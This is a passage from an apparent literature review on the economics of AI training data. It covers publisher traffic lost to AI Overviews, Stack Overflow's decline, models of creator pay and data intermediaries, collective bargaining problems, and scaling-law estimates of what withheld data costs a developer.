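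Lermen and colleagues note that the users they studied were easier to identify than most, since people who link to their own LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide. These users had also all written a lot. The study is strong evidence that a little effort to stay anonymous no longer protects people much, but it does not measure what a model can infer about someone who has written nothing.

An inference can also help the person it concerns. In Sun's insurance example, the insurer charges the high premium to anyone it thinks is more than one-third likely to value cover highly. A retailer gives the insurer information about one customer, which also changes the insurer's view of people who resemble her, even if they never dealt with the retailer.

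- Anna starts at 31 per cent and pays the low premium. There is a one-in-four chance that the retailer's disclosure raises the insurer's estimate to 37.5 per cent, and then she loses her discount.
- Beth starts at 35 per cent and pays the high premium. There is a three-in-four chance that the disclosure brings the estimate just below one-third, and then she gains a discount.

Counting both the insurer's profit and the customer's benefit, the disclosure produces a loss of 0.16 in Anna's case and a gain of 0.50 in Beth's. With no regulation, the total gain is 0.35. Data minimisation, which Sun reads as a ban on using the retailer's record to price anyone else, reduces the total to zero. If each woman could instead veto that use in her own case, as Sun proposes, only Anna would, and the total gain would be 0.50.

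The veto does better than either alternative because what is best for each person is also best for society in her case. A regulator would not have to work out who gains. But the law would have to make the insurer honor the veto, because the insurer earns more by applying the record to Anna as well as to Beth.

Sun assumes that Anna and Beth know where they stand with the insurer and how closely their data resemble the first customer's. Few people know this, and someone who guesses wrong could veto sharing that would have earned her a discount. A data intermediary might be able to work this out for its members. The result also assumes that the retailer cannot sell its data. If it can, and enough people resemble its customer, Sun finds that the retailer reveals everything instead of sharing selectively.

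### Work that a model replaces

A model can also harm people by doing what they do for a living. The clearest measurement so far concerns web publishers. Google now puts AI Overviews, summaries written by a model, on many of its search pages, and readers satisfied with a summary have less reason to visit the sites it draws on.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this with a browser extension. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google on a desktop computer, and followed them for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group. For another, it removed the overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

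About 42 per cent of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, while people for whom the extension hid it clicked on 0.61. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches without an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In a later summary with revised figures, Agarwal and Sen reported that clicks fell by 39.8 per cent and searches without any click rose by 34.5 per cent. Clicks on advertisements did not change.

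Users seemed to get little in return, since those without overviews were as satisfied with their searches and found information as easily. Google has said that the remaining visits are of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they reached. *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, a second experiment from 2026 cited in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), reports the same two findings in its title.

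Observational data also suggest that overviews reduce clicks. In a panel of users from 2025, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. The questions that trigger overviews differ from those that don't, so this gap alone is weak evidence of an effect. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a trade survey in which premium publishers' traffic from Google Search fell by a median of 10 per cent year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. That fall is much smaller than 39.8 per cent, as expected when many searches show no overview, though other changes may also have affected traffic.

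A publisher can do little about this alone. Agarwal and Sen argue that if a publisher were allowed to opt out of the overviews, Google could still write a summary from other publishers' pages, and the reader would still have no need to click. They add that links inside the overviews supply only about 8 per cent of all clicks, so a publisher that stays in does not gain much either.

The experiment is less certain evidence about the effects of training. An overview uses pages Google retrieves at the time of the search, while an image model draws a daisy from what it learned months earlier. The experiment also measured clicks, not income, and did not measure commissions for illustrators. Still, the effect on a seller could be similar, and a model's picture, unlike an overview, has no link to the people whose work the model learned from.

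### Public sources that people stop adding to

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Its archive has been an important source of training data, and models trained on it now answer many of the same questions in private. An early study cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) found that activity on the site fell by 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

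Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, looked at which questions disappeared. They used an AI model to grade 54,600 questions sampled from the two years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the total to 7 per cent, and intermediate ones from 53 to 35 per cent, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The easy questions disappeared mainly from topics on which the site already had a lot of material, where models had the most to learn from. Across 30 programming languages, the shift was larger in the more widely used ones. When they repeated the topic analysis on 2019 to 2022, they found no similar shift.

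They conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists, but a larger share of advanced questions cannot establish that. If the total number of questions fell by more than about 72 per cent, there were fewer advanced questions at the end than at the start, even though they made up more than half of those left.

Losing basic questions may not matter much where the site already had hundreds of similar ones. It matters more for new software, since the first questions about a new tool are often basic and no archive answers them yet. The knowledge also moves from public to private hands. Anyone could read an answer on Stack Overflow and any developer could train on it, but when a programmer asks a chatbot instead, only the company that runs it has the conversation. This makes it easier for companies to hoard the nonrival data that Jones and Tonetti want firms to share more widely.

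### Evidence of benefits

Wider use of data can also help people who had no say in it. In August 2024, LinkedIn began training its generative AI on members' data by default. LinkedIn stopped using Hong Kong members' data on 11 October 2024, after the city's privacy regulator objected, and resumed on 3 November 2025. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared firms in Hong Kong with firms in Singapore, where LinkedIn had not stopped, over the 12 months before and after the restriction.

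Relative to Singapore, Hong Kong's labour market got worse on several measures:

- Staff turnover rose by about 15 per cent.
- Job advertisements stayed up 3.4 days longer, an increase of 11 per cent.
- The share of advertisements that led to a hire fell by about 6 per cent.
- Wages fell by about 2 per cent.

The effects on turnover and tenure were larger at small firms, which depend more on online recruitment. The share of advertisements that led to a hire recovered after LinkedIn resumed training. If these estimates are right, members who agreed to training on their data were helping employers and jobseekers who had never thought about it. The estimates would also mean that data from the rest of the world could not fully replace Hong Kong's, so its members had something to bargain with as a group.

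There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Chen and colleagues could not observe LinkedIn's algorithms, and a comparison of two cities can pick up anything else that changed in one of them. When they added South Korea, Taiwan and Japan to the comparison, the estimated effect on turnover fell to a tenth of its original size, though the effect on tenure grew somewhat. They describe the results as similar, which is hard to accept for turnover. They also report that turnover fell immediately when LinkedIn introduced the policy in August 2024, by about 30 per cent of the average, which is odd because new training data would normally take some time to improve a product. The study is better evidence that such benefits may exist than of how large they are, and it does not measure what Hong Kong's members gained in privacy.

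A different benefit arises when one firm's data are useless for another firm's predictions. Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, studied a hiring platform in Mexico that gives applicants for low-skilled jobs a standard 42-question personality test. The platform trains a separate model for each client to predict who will stay longer than 90 days. For each of the three large employers in the study, at least 85 per cent of the time, the firm's model ranked a worker who stayed above one who left. When applied to workers at the other firms, the model did no better than chance.

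Pooling the data would therefore not have improved these models, but comparing their predictions revealed better matches between applicants and firms. Alidaee and colleagues ran 172,242 applications through all three models to find the firm where each applicant had the best prospects. Sending applicants there instead of where they had applied would have raised their predicted chance of staying by 26.9 percentage points for the fifth with the highest test scores, and by 16.4 points for the fifth with the lowest. Some of that gain arises because one firm keeps more of its staff, whoever they are. Adjusting for this reduces the gains to about 20 and 14 points.

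These are predictions, and nobody redirected the applicants. They are probably too high, because picking the best of three uncertain estimates tends to favour whichever one is too optimistic. The firms also have a limited number of jobs, so not all of them could take every applicant who would suit them best. Even if the real gains are much smaller, only the platform can find them, since no applicant or employer sees all three models. Applicants would benefit only if the platform chose to act on the comparison or had to share it with them.

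## Are individual rights enough, or does the market need a collective bargainer?

If every creator had a firm right to refuse, a developer that wanted a botanical illustrator's drawings would have to offer a price she accepts, but that price could still be low. People already have this right in the models of Acemoglu and colleagues and of Bergemann and colleagues, and prices fall anyway when their data overlap. Those models take the data as given, but an illustrator also decides how much care to put into her next drawing, so low pay could mean worse drawings.

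Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) conclude from a model in *Market Design for AI* that individual rights give creators too little reason to do good work, even if bargaining costs nothing. They propose an intermediary that bargains for everyone.

### What a creator supplies when one firm sets the price

In their model, users ask a question whose best answer is an unknown number $X$. Each creator's work is an imperfect version of that answer:

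$$s_i = X + \varepsilon_i + \beta_i\eta.$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the creator's own error, whose variance $1/h_i$ falls as her effort $h_i$ rises. Creators also share an error $\eta$, such as a convention or a common prejudice, and $\beta_i$ measures how strongly it affects her work. $\beta_i$ is near zero for an original creator and high for an imitator. Effort costs a creator $ch_i^2/2$, so each extra unit costs her more than the last.

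In this economic model, a single AI firm offers each creator a price per unit of effort and combines everyone's work into its best estimate of $X$. The firm earns 1 for each unit of precision, which is the inverse of the estimate's variance. If the law lets the firm take the work without paying, no creator makes any effort. This result exaggerates the damage to most illustrators, because creators in the model have no other customers.

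Now suppose creators have full rights over their work and there is no shared error. Total precision is then the sum of everyone's effort, and we can consider each creator separately.

1. A creator who gets a price $p$ per unit maximises $ph - ch^2/2$, so she supplies $h = p/c$.
2. To obtain effort $h$, the firm must therefore pay $ch$ per unit, or $ch^2$ in total.
3. The firm maximises $h - ch^2$. It chooses $h = 1/(2c)$ and pays 1/2 per unit.
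4. The real cost of the effort is only $ch^2/2$, so the best outcome for society maximises $h - ch^2/2$. That gives $h = 1/c$, at a price of 1.

The firm stops buying at half the efficient level because a higher price for the last unit would apply to all the earlier units too. This loses a quarter of the possible surplus. This ordinary monopsony power arises even without any overlap between creators. A right to refuse does not remove it, since the creator gains by accepting the low price.

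### The originality penalty

Overlap determines which creators fall furthest short. Suppose $N$ creators fully share one error ($\beta = 1$) with variance 1. If each makes effort $h$, the model's precision is $Nh/(1+Nh)$, which stays below 1 however many creators there are. A small increase in any creator's effort raises precision by $1/(1+Nh)^2$ per unit of effort.

In society's best outcome, the value of an extra unit of effort equals its cost to the creator, $ch$. The firm instead sets that value equal to $2ch$, as if effort cost twice as much, because raising effort also means paying more for the effort it already buys. For an original creator, whose effort is always worth the same per unit, doubling the cost halves the effort. For imitators, a cut in effort makes the remaining effort more valuable, so the firm cuts less. When $N$ is large, the value of an extra unit is close to $1/(Nh)^2$,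 so $h^3$ is inversely proportional to cost. Doubling the cost then divides effort by the cube root of 2, which leaves about 0.79 of the best level.

With $c = 1$, the formulas give:

| | Best effort per creator | Effort at the firm's price | Proportion kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original creator | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 creator with the shared error | 0.466 | 0.297 | 0.64 |
| 10 such creators | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.72 |
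| 100 such creators | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 such creators | 0.0021 | 0.0016 | 0.79 |

Dai and colleagues call this pattern the "originality penalty". The penalty is that original creators fall further short of the effort that would be best for society, even though the firm pays them much more. It pays 0.5 per unit to the original creator and 0.03 to each of the 100 imitators.

It also has exceptions. In one example with two creators, the more imitative one should supply 0.020 units of effort but supplies 0.036, because the other creator's shortfall makes her work more useful. In another, her work overlaps so heavily that, at the effort levels best for society, it would only cancel out the shared error. She then supplies 49 per cent of the effort that would be best for society and the less imitative creator supplies 69 per cent, the reverse of the usual order.

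Low prices for redundant work look less like a fault in this model than in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. If thousands of illustrators have already drawn a common daisy in the same way, society gains little from the effort of drawing another, and a price near zero reflects that. A collective could still have good reasons to seek more money for those illustrators, such as lost commissions, but this model offers only weak support for paying them to draw more daisies.

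### The curse of precision

Dai and colleagues then model the market over time. The firm holds stocks of original and imitative data, and both lose value as the world changes, so the firm must keep buying data. Imitators also use the AI, and as it becomes more precise, they rely on it more and the variance of their shared error grows.

The firm pays every creator the same price. Once it has plenty of imitative data, more of it is worth almost nothing, while a unit of original effort is worth at most 1. If $N_O$ original creators and $N_C$ imitators sell at price $p$, the firm avoids a loss on new data only if

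$$p \le \frac{N_O}{N_O + N_C}.$$

With nine imitators for every original creator, the price cannot exceed 0.1. Dai and colleagues assume that imitators respond more strongly than original creators to a higher price, so raising it would make matters worse. Some original creators may then find better-paid work elsewhere.

If everyone who supplies original data leaves, imitative data alone cannot raise the model's precision above a fixed ceiling. With the other quantities set to 1, that ceiling is 1 if imitators do not rely on the AI. It falls to 0.62 if the variance of their shared error rises by one unit for each unit of the model's precision, and to 0.39 if it rises by four. A model that had passed the ceiling with the help of original data would lose precision as that data aged. Models trained on their own output are already known to deteriorate, which is called "model collapse", but here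 the decline happens even though people keep supplying new work.

The argument depends on several strong assumptions:

- **One price for everyone.** Dai and colleagues justify this by the difficulty of verifying originality, especially in bulk licences. They acknowledge that a firm able to pay original creators more could keep them. Developers that hire experts already pay different rates.
- **A short-sighted buyer.** The firm maximises its immediate profit and cannot commit to supporting original creators for later benefit. A developer that expected to need their work in five years would have a reason to pay more now.
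- **Creators who lean on AI.** The shared error grows in direct proportion to the model's precision. Better tools might instead help some creators to notice their errors.

Dai and colleagues also don't prove that original creators will leave, since that depends on what they could earn elsewhere. In their model, the firm has no other way to improve its answers, such as running code to see whether it works. The "curse" is therefore a plausible risk in fields where judgement is hard to check and developers buy in bulk, but it is a poor forecast for AI as a whole.

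### A unit price and a lump sum

Their remedy is an intermediary through which all creators sell. Insisting on the efficient price per unit would not be enough. In the original creators' case that price is 1, at which the firm hands over everything the data earns. The firm would make a loss after contributing to the intermediary's running costs, so it would not sign.

Dai and colleagues conclude that such "linear" prices generally leave the buyer in deficit, but their formulas don't support so general a claim. With the 100 imitators, the data is worth 0.80 and the firm pays only 0.16 at efficient unit prices, so it could easily cover some running costs. The problem is then that each creator gains only 0.0008 after the cost of their effort and may well prefer to do something else. In both cases, a single price has to induce the right effort and divide the money acceptably, and it usually cannot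 do both.

The intermediary therefore adds a lump sum:

1. It works out the best effort for each creator and sets her unit price equal to the value of her last unit.
2. It adds up the value of the data and subtracts the creators' effort costs, its own running costs and what everyone would get without a deal. What is left is the gain from the deal.
3. It bargains with the firm over that gain. The creators' part depends on their bargaining power.
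4. It sets the firm's lump sum to produce the agreed split. The lump sum does not change with effort, so it leaves the incentive from the unit price intact.
5. It makes sure each creator gets at least her outside option, and then divides the creators' part of the gain by contribution.

For the last step, Dai and colleagues imagine building the dataset from nothing, with everyone's effort growing in the same proportion, and credit each creator with the value she adds along the way. The 100 imitators' credits add up to the full 0.80 their data is worth, before costs. Their marginal contributions, which value all their effort at the rate of the last unit, would total only 0.16.

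In an example where two original illustrators have $c = 1$, the intermediary costs 0.1 to run, and bargaining power is equal, the result depends heavily on whether the developer can bypass the intermediary.

| | Each illustrator sells alone | Intermediary; no data without a deal | Intermediary; developer could still buy from each alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per illustrator | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Each illustrator's gain after effort costs | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.163 |
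| Developer's profit | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.575 |
| Total after running costs | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The illustrators gain most when the developer has no other way to get their work. If the developer can still buy from each illustrator separately, it will accept only a collective deal that leaves it better off than buying separately, and the illustrators' extra gain falls by more than half. An intermediary that cost more than 0.25 to run would use up the whole benefit.

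Dai and colleagues describe the lump sum as a way to support innovative work, but in this example the intermediary pays it to the developer. In the middle column, the developer's unit payments total 2, the full value of the data. The intermediary has to give 0.45 back, so it deducts 0.275 from each illustrator's pay of 1. The illustrators are still better off because they sell twice as much effort at twice the price.

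### What the remedy assumes

Bargaining power is an input to this model. Without any, creators would work at the efficient level but gain nothing beyond their outside options. The AI firm could even reach the same efficient outcome without an intermediary, by paying the efficient unit price and charging each creator an entry fee equal to her entire gain. Dai and colleagues object that creators would distrust such a fee and that the firm might not pay the promised wages afterwards. Even so, a collective mainly helps creators by getting them a larger share of the gain, and it needs some bargaining power to do that.

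The intermediary must also know each creator's originality, effort, costs and outside option. Dai and colleagues point out that developers already measure quality with tools such as tests for code, scoring guides and experts' credentials. These may work for paid specialists but would be little help in judging ten years of recipes on a forum. This requirement is also in some tension with the curse of precision, which arises because nobody can verify who is original. An intermediary that could verify originality might tell the developer, which could then pay original creators more. That would remove their reason to leave, though the developer, as a dominant buyer, would still underpay them.

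Setting the overall price may get harder with time. Today an intermediary can look at what people pay for drawings or articles, but if training AI became the main use for such work, there would be no separate market price to refer to.

### Inefficiency without a dominant buyer

Competition between developers might solve the problem of monopsony power, but the market can still fail because of what the buyer does with the data. *Competitive Markets for Personal Data* (Galperti, Liu and Perego, 2024) shows this in a model where the buyer takes prices as given and one person's data reveal nothing about another.

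The buyer is a platform that introduces customers to a merchant. Suppose there are 100 customers, of whom 40 value a product at 1 and 60 value it at 2. A customer who keeps her data has an alternative worth 0.5. The platform mainly wants to please customers and earns 0.3 for each unit they gain.

The platform can help by hiding which customers are high-value and which are low-value. If it presents 40 of each as one group, the merchant earns as much by charging everyone 1 as by charging 2 and selling only to half, so it charges 1. Each high-value customer gains 1. The low-value customers gain nothing, since the product is worth only 1 to them, but without them in the group the merchant would charge the high-value customers 2.

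The market doesn't pay the low-value customers for that help. The platform will offer at most 0.3 for their data, and they want 0.5, so they stay out. The merchant would then charge the remaining customers 2, so they stay out as well. Total welfare, excluding the merchant's, is 50, when it could have been 62.

The market can also draw in too many people. If the platform earned 1 per unit and the alternative were worth 0.3, all 60 high-value customers would join, hoping for the low price. Only 40 could get it, and the other 20 would give up their alternatives for nothing.

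Galperti and colleagues offer three remedies, which work as follows in the first example:

- **A data union.** It sells the 80 useful records to the platform for 12. The low-value members need 20 to make joining worthwhile, so the union must collect at least 8 from high-value members.
- **Taxes on data sales.** The government pays each low-value seller 0.2 and charges each high-value seller 0.5.
- **Prices that depend on use.** The platform pays 0.8 for a low-value customer's data. A high-value customer pays 0.5 for a guarantee that the platform will use hers to get her the low price.

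All three produce the same efficient result. The union requires the most trust from its members, because they can leave but cannot decide whether it sells their data. Galperti and colleagues note that a union run for the platform's benefit would be just as efficient. It would sell the same 80 records, but the platform would keep the whole gain of 12, leaving customers no better off than if they had kept their data.

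This market failure applies more to shopping and advertising than to model training, because it occurs only when a platform uses people's data in dealing with those same people. It still shows that more competition among buyers would not always be enough.

### Consent given one creator at a time

A right to opt out is also weaker when everyone has to use it separately. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, study a platform whose AI competes with its creators for an audience. The platform offers a share of its AI revenue to creators who let the AI use their work. If nobody has agreed yet, a creator does best to agree when the revenue share offered exceeds her share of the platform's content. Large creators therefore tend to refuse, because their work would strengthen a rival that takes much of their audience. The smallest agree first, which makes the AI stronger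 and lowers the offer that others will accept.

Keinan and Ben-Porat's formulas imply that, with 20 equal creators, an offer of 6 per cent would win over all of them. If the AI gets half as much quality out of shared work as people see in the original, and the creators' output stays the same, each creator then earns 31 per cent less than if they had all refused. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare such a cascade to a prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that are best for each person leave everyone worse off. By the same formula, a union that controlled all 20 creators' work would refuse any offer below 100 per cent. The figure is this high because the AI in this model only takes the audience away from creators and never attracts a larger one.

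A collective has much less power if the developer can get similar data elsewhere. In *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025), a content firm may even pay an AI platform to take its data. In one example, the platform could hire experts to replace everything the firm has, and the firm would then lose all its users. If the firm instead pays the platform to take 68 per cent of its data, hiring the experts is no longer worthwhile, and the firm keeps 32 per cent of its users. The result depends on the experts fully replacing the firm's data, which is an extreme case, but a collective of ordinary web writers could face a milder version of the same problem.

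### Payment that costs creators their customers

Creators who are paid for training data may lose other income. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like the picture library Shutterstock, which sells creators' work alongside images from an AI trained on it. The platform has two creators, one of whom produces better work. Either can leave and take her data with her, which would make the AI worse.

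If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to protect the weaker creator's sales, since she would otherwise leave. It does so by keeping the price of human work low. If it shares AI revenue with the creators, the weaker creator will stay even if she sells nothing, so the platform raises the price of human work and sends more customers to the AI. With the values that Luo and colleagues use for illustration, their formulas give:

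| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Customers buying from the weaker creator | 5% | 0% |
| Customers buying from the stronger creator | 35% | 7.5% |
| Customers buying from the AI | 60% | 92.5% |
| Price of human work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI work | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | 0 | 0.071 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | 0.028 | 0.081 |
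| Platform's profit | 0.429 | 0.389 |
| Customers' gain | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.519 | 0.544 |

The AI has the same quality and price in both cases. Payment makes both creators better off, though the weaker one now earns all her income from supplying training data. Customers lose nearly all their gain, because the platform charges more for human work and prices AI images at their full value to the buyer. The total rises only because AI images suit each customer's taste perfectly in the basic model. If customers needed enough effort to get a good image, the weaker creator would regain some sales.

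Here the platform would rather not pay, so a law or a collective would have to force it to. A collective that bargained only over training fees could get its members more money but leave them without customers. An illustrator who cares mainly about income might accept that, while one who wants people to see and commission her drawings might prefer a minimum share of the platform's sales.

The result probably applies to fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. Each creator in the model is hard to replace and so has leverage alone, which most illustrators lack. The platform in the model also loses a creator's data when she leaves. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that if the platform had permanent rights to her past work, it would have less reason to protect her sales, even if it didn't pay her. Many creators whose work developers have already copied may be in that position, so paying them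 would not weaken any existing protection of their sales.

### What can go wrong inside a collective

These models mostly treat a collective as a single person who knows everything and wants what its members want. In practice, both the members and the people who run the collective can undermine it.

Some people may benefit from a collective without joining it. If a union of chatbot users won a shorter retention period for everyone, users who had paid no dues would get it too. Others may accept the buyer's offer while the rest hold out. Applied to the 20 equal creators above, Keinan and Ben-Porat's formulas imply that the first creator to accept gains about 0.5 per cent, while each of the other 19 loses about 2.4 per cent. The last to accept gains 1.3 per cent by doing so, so the incentive to accept grows as more creators do. Dai and colleagues leave open whether creators would join a collective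 voluntarily or whether the law would have to require it.

Members can also free-ride by working less. If 100 illustrators split their revenue equally, one who puts in more effort keeps only a hundredth of the extra revenue. Dai and colleagues' unit prices prevent this only if the intermediary can observe effort.

Holdouts are more of a problem when members' data complement each other. Suppose a medical dataset is worth 10 with records from all ten hospitals and nothing if one is missing. If nine have signed, the tenth can demand almost the full 10, so every hospital has a reason to wait and be the last. When data overlap, no one has this leverage, because the developer can manage without any one person. The greater risk for a collective of illustrators, whose data overlap, is therefore that members leave, while for a collective of hospitals it is that some refuse to join. Galperti and colleagues'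 union avoids the second risk by deciding for its members which data to sell, which means that an individual can neither delay a sale nor veto it.

Even members who all want a deal may disagree about how to divide the money. Luo and colleagues compare two ways of dividing the creators' part of AI revenue. In the example above, an equal split gives each creator 0.076. A split by contribution to the AI's quality gives the weaker creator 0.056 and the stronger one 0.097. The platform pays the same total either way, so the dispute is entirely between the members. If the weaker creator's data added much less to quality, a split by contribution might not cover her costs, and she could leave. Dai and colleagues' scheme guards against this by guaranteeing every member at least what she could earn elsewhere, but in practice that gives members a reason to exaggerate that amount.

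Managers may also serve themselves or the buyer. A manager on commission would gain from selling data that privacy-minded members would rather keep private. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the intermediary is regulated. Competition between intermediaries may not solve it. In an earlier version of his model, Ichihashi found that an outcome with more concentrated data benefits intermediaries and hurts consumers.

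Freedman proposes elected data unions, inspired by the "industrial democracy" that labour organisers demanded in the early twentieth century. Members could remove managers who betrayed their interests. Elections would work less well if members could not tell a good deal from a bad one, and the developer usually knows far more than they do about what their data is worth.

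## What would an AI developer lose if a group withheld its data?

A collective's bargaining power, which Dai and colleagues' model takes as given, depends largely on what the developer would lose without a deal. That loss is the group's joint marginal contribution, given the data the developer already holds and the substitutes it could get. Suppose an association of medical publishers has articles that would add $10 million to the value of a model. If the developer could instead spend $2 million on commissioned articles that add nine-tenths as much value, refusing the deal would cost it $3 million, made up of the $2 million it spends and the $1 million of value the substitutes don't provide. The association could then get at most $3 million.

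Developers rarely disclose which sources they train on, let alone what each source is worth to them. The evidence therefore comes from formulas, from small models that researchers trained with and without certain data, and from tests of what commercial models have memorized.

### What a 2022 scaling law implies

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted this one:

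$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the next token on average. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow.

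The formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They put the loss of an ideal predictor at 1.69. Their published values are $\alpha = 0.34$ and $A = 406.4$ for the model term, and $\beta = 0.28$ and $B = 410.7$ for the data term. With these values, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.94, of which the data term makes up 0.163. If a group withheld 10 per cent of the data, that term would grow by a factor of $0.9^{-0.28} \approx 1.03$, and the loss would rise by 0.005. If it withheld half, the loss would rise by 0.035.

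Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in these values. They reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and showed that the fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made the predictions worse. Their re-estimate makes withheld data matter less:

| Data withheld | Rise in loss, 2022 values | Rise in loss, 2024 re-estimate |
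|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| 90% | 0.148 | 0.099 |

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a separate fit to different web text, which gives almost the same results as the re-estimate, 0.003 if a tenth of the data is withheld and 0.021 if half is.

These changes are small. When the loss rises by 0.005, the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically falls by about 0.5 per cent, for example from 20 per cent to 19.9 per cent. A rise of 0.035 lowers it by about 3.4 per cent.

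The loss rises faster than the amount of data withheld, which gives groups a reason to act together. If five groups each hold a tenth of the data, each can raise the loss by about 0.005 by withholding its data alone, for a total of about 0.024. Together they can raise it by 0.035, or 43 per cent more.

A developer could also make up for missing data with a larger model. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training a larger model on less data need not take much more of it. On the 2024 re-estimate, a developer that lost a tenth of its data could reach the same loss with a model 11 per cent larger and almost the same computing power. If it lost half, it would need a model 2.4 times as large and 22 per cent more computing power. On the 2022 values, losing half would require a model 4.9 times as large and about 2.5 times the computing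 power. A larger model also costs more to run each time someone uses it.

All of this describes Chinchilla, a model from 2022, and the formula is uncertain even for that model. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed used at most 318 billion tokens, less than a quarter of Chinchilla's training data. Developers now also train some models on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, because small models cost less to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The last tenth of the data probably matters even less to those models. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models in very long training runs keep learning, but more slowly than the law predicts.

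Average loss barely reflects gaps in specialised knowledge, which is a bigger problem for bargaining. The formula assumes that the missing data are a random sample, but a real group would withhold one kind of data. Suppose one token in a thousand concerns rare diseases, and that without specialist journals the model's loss on those tokens rises by 1. The probability it gives to the right token would fall by about 63 per cent. The average loss would rise by only 0.001, a fifth of the increase from removing a random tenth of the data, but a doctor asking about a rare disease would get much worse answers.

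### Training without sites that opt out

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers not to copy their pages. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what a developer would lose by obeying these files. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every page whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8 per cent. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other using the reduced one.

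Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the opted-out sites scored 42.8 on average, and the model trained on all the data scored 42.5. Without one of those tests, the model trained on all the data would lead by 41.4 to 41.1. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4 per cent of the tokens, the average was 42.6. On this evidence, a model's general ability hardly depends on the sites that opt out.

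Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so other web pages replaced the missing ones. The experiment therefore shows how well the rest of the web can substitute for these sites. It provides little evidence about what a developer would lose if it had already used all the good text it can find.

Opting out also did not remove all the publishers' text. In the full collection, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* article. After the researchers removed the sites that opted out, 0.267 per cent still did, often because another site had republished the article. A newspaper that blocks crawlers may therefore need the cooperation of everyone who republishes its articles.

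Medical data mattered more. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Including news sites brought no consistent gain. The medical gains are small enough that chance may explain some of them, and they barely appeared in a model with much less training. They still suggest that medical publishers have more bargaining power than newspapers when a developer wants training data. Newspapers may have more leverage when a developer wants current news, which earlier training data can't include.

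### Training only on openly licensed text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) went much further and used only text that was in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it. The text came from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. They trained two models called Comma on it, each with 7 billion parameters, and compared them with models of about the same size that other developers had trained on unlicensed text.

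| Model | Text | Training tokens | Average score on 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | Openly licensed | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 | Unlicensed | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA | Unlicensed | 1 trillion | 54.5 |
| Comma 2T | Openly licensed | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | Unlicensed | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM | Unlicensed | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unlicensed | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

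On average, Comma matched most models with the same amount of training, but the results varied widely by subject. On one coding test, Comma 1T scored 36.5 and Llama 1 scored 19.9. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, Comma scored 62.6 and Llama scored 76.2. Kandpal and colleagues note that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports, and their collection has few of these. So the writing of hobbyists, such as people who post recipes on forums, may be hard to replace collectively, even though no one person's writing is.

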